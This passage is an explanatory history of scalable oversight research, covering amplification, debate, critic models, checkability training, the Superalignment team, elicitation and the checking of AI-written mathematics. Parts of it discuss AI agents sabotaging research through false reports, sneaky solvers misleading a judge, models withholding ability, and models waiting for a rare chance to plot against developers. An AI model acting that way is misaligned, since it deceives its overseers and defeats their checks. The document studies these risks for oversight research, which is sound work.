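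The ELK report gives a further reason. Christiano had come to think the most serious difficulties would remain even if debate and amplification worked perfectly. If these methods produced honest AI assistants that helped people do science much faster, ordinary training might still find useful knowledge more cheaply than science can. For example, a successor to AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, might cost much less to train than a system that could also explain why each protein folds as it does, so a developer who insisted on the explanation would fall behind.

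This argument is good evidence that amplification isn't sufficient, but not that it's useless. Christiano and colleagues recommended pushing amplification, debate and recursive reward modelling as far as possible in practice. Christiano had spent years mostly writing code, but told Filan that he now stared at whiteboards.

Ought turned to building Elicit, a research assistant that uses language models, and Elicit became a separate company in 2023. The weak results of Ought's experiments presumably contributed to this. The arrival of GPT-3 probably mattered too, because a model could now do many of the small steps that Ought had been paying people to do.

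### Model-written critiques

Companies most readily adopted the part of these schemes in which a model points out flaws. William Saunders, who in 2016 had proposed penalties for getting caught, was the lead author of OpenAI's *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022). The paper found that model-written critiques helped people find flaws in summaries that they would otherwise have missed. It also found signs that even large models could detect flaws that they couldn't or didn't describe.

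In his 2024 talk, Leike described a critic that OpenAI had later trained to find bugs in programs. People inserted bugs into ChatGPT's answers and wrote down what they had done. OpenAI then used RLHF to train a model to give helpful criticism of answers like these. The critic missed far fewer of the inserted bugs than ChatGPT did. Leike loosely estimated that the gain was equivalent to using about 30 times as much computing in the initial training.

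A harder test measured whether the critic helped people judge programs that contained a model's own mistakes, without letting those people run the programs or write tests. They did better on average with the critic, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance, and Leike called the result "a resounding 'maybe'". This gap between planted and natural flaws also limits the use of spoiled work as labels.

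In a related experiment, which Leike called checkability training, OpenAI trained a model to make its work easier to judge. An honest solver tried to answer school mathematics problems correctly and convince a small model that its answers were right. A sneaky solver tried to convince the small model of a wrong solution. The small model learned to tell them apart. Unlike debaters, the two solvers did not reply to each other or choose which side to take.

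As OpenAI trained a solver to write more legible solutions, people who had 45 seconds to check an honest solution became faster and more accurate. When OpenAI trained a solver only to be correct, people got worse at checking its solutions. But the more legible solver was much less accurate than it could have been. Leike thought it might do better if it could work privately first and then write a clear solution, but OpenAI hadn't tried this while he was there.

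### Who still works on debate

Debate has kept more of its original form than amplification. Google DeepMind trained models with debate in 2026, and university groups still test it with people and models. Irving took the idea to the UK government's AI Security Institute, where he also worked on prover-estimator debate.

In 2025 Buhl and colleagues at the institute asked what it would take to rely on debate in practice. They sketched a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Their example is an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and could sabotage it, for instance by reporting false results. The argument that it won't do so rests on four claims:

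1. Training has made the agent good at debate.
2. An agent that is good at debate is mostly honest.
3. Continued training keeps it honest while the company is using it.
4. The company uses it only where some mistakes are tolerable.

The argument depends mostly on the second claim, the one that obfuscated arguments and biased judges could undermine. The third brings back the problem of cost, because the company has to keep collecting good judgements for as long as it uses the agent. Buhl and colleagues didn't claim that any existing system satisfies the argument.

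Researchers have since studied biased judges directly. According to Carro and colleagues, Voudouris and colleagues (2026) showed that consistent errors by judges could let dishonest debaters win, and suggested using diverse juries. Carro and colleagues tried panels of three to seven judges, but no way of combining the AI judges' verdicts significantly improved the panel's accuracy. When copies of one model discussed a debate, a minority that was right gave up its answer more often than a minority that was wrong, even if it had started out more confident. The pattern reversed when the panel contained different models, which gives some support to using diverse juries.

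### Withheld ability and the Superalignment team

OpenAI made withheld ability a major research goal in July 2023, when it set up its Superalignment team under Leike and its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever. In *Introducing Superalignment*, OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured so far and aimed to solve the main technical problems within four years. The team planned to build an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as people, then use it to work on aligning more capable systems. Its weak-to-strong experiments tested whether a weak overseer could bring out abilities that a stronger model already had.

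Leike explained the reasoning behind the plan in a 2024 talk. The automated researcher needs to be only slightly better than people and just trustworthy enough for them to rely on its work. People should find it easier to judge alignment research than to produce it, and AI assistants could make judging easier still. The problem then is getting the system to use its full ability on research that nobody can grade with certainty.

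A model that holds back through laziness seems less alarming than one that plots against its developers. Leike argued that solving the first problem would largely solve the second. If bad behaviour is easier to detect than to carry out, a monitor using its full ability should catch an agent of similar size. An agent that puts all its ability into its task also has none left for plotting.

Neither argument is conclusive. Christiano's toy model of informed oversight showed that detection isn't always the easier job. Leike acknowledged that a model could behave well almost all the time and wait for a rare opportunity, but answered that it would still have to use some of its ability on every task to check whether the opportunity had come. That may take very little, and developers have no good way to measure whether a model is using the last 1% of its ability.

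The team lasted less than a year. OpenAI dissolved it after Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024. Leike said publicly that he had disagreed with the company's leaders about priorities and that his team had struggled to get computing power. So the closure had little to do with whether the team's approach was working. Leike went to Anthropic, where research on the same problem is usually called elicitation.

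*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, a 2025 paper from Anthropic and several other institutions, goes further than weak-to-strong training by removing the overseer's labels. Wen, Ankner and colleagues had a model label examples itself. Their procedure searched for labels that the model could predict from one another and that didn't contradict each other, then trained the model on them. On tasks such as checking school mathematics, this worked as well as training on the right answers and better than training on labels from ordinary human raters.

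Like CCS, the method relies on consistency, and it has a similar weakness. It can bring out only ideas that are already prominent in the model. When Wen and colleagues tested it on an invented preference for poems that mention the sun, it did no better than guessing, because nothing in the model marked those poems as better. The method would be a poor way to teach a model an unusual preference, and the most consistent set of labels is not guaranteed to be the true one.

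In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, developers train a model on evaluations of different quality and tell it how good each one is. They can then ask for the answer that an ideal evaluator would approve of, although no such evaluator took part in training. The model might instead extrapolate to the judgment of a very careful person, which would bring back the human simulator.

### The 722 manuscripts

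On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model, announcing them in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. They include results about the Riemann zeta function and a special case of the Hodge conjecture, subjects that few people know well enough to judge. A specialist who checked one manuscript a week would need about 14 years to check them all.

Many of the manuscripts come with proofs in Lean, a language for writing mathematics so precisely that a computer can check every step. For these, nobody has to search a long argument for a hidden mistake. People still have to check that the formal statement matches the manuscript's claim. For example, any statement about all numbers greater than 10 and less than 5 is true, because there are no such numbers, so Lean will accept a proof of it. Checking the definitions and the final statement takes expertise,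 but usually much less work than checking the proof.

The remaining manuscripts are closer to the situation Christiano worried about. The Next Web, in *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (October 2026), reported OpenAI's warning that results without formal proofs could contain errors. Mathematicians will have to read those arguments or find a way to formalise them. Mathematics is still an unusually favourable case, because a Lean proof removes the problem of obfuscated arguments by writing out the whole argument, and no equivalent language exists for showing that a company can repay its debts.

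### The four versions in late 2026

| Version | First clear statement | Later names | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", June 2016 | Reward modelling, RLHF, AI feedback | Kept as everyday engineering. Semi-supervised reinforcement learning mostly dropped. |
| Missing knowledge | Christiano's blog, April 2016 | Ascription universality, ELK | Kept under the name ELK. No general solution, though probes work in some tests. |
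| Difficulty | Christiano, December 2014 | Amplification, debate, sandwiching | Full amplification apparently dropped. Debate and model-written critiques continue. |
| Withheld ability | Cotra, March 2021 | Weak-to-strong generalization, elicitation | Kept, and active at AI companies after the Superalignment team closed. |
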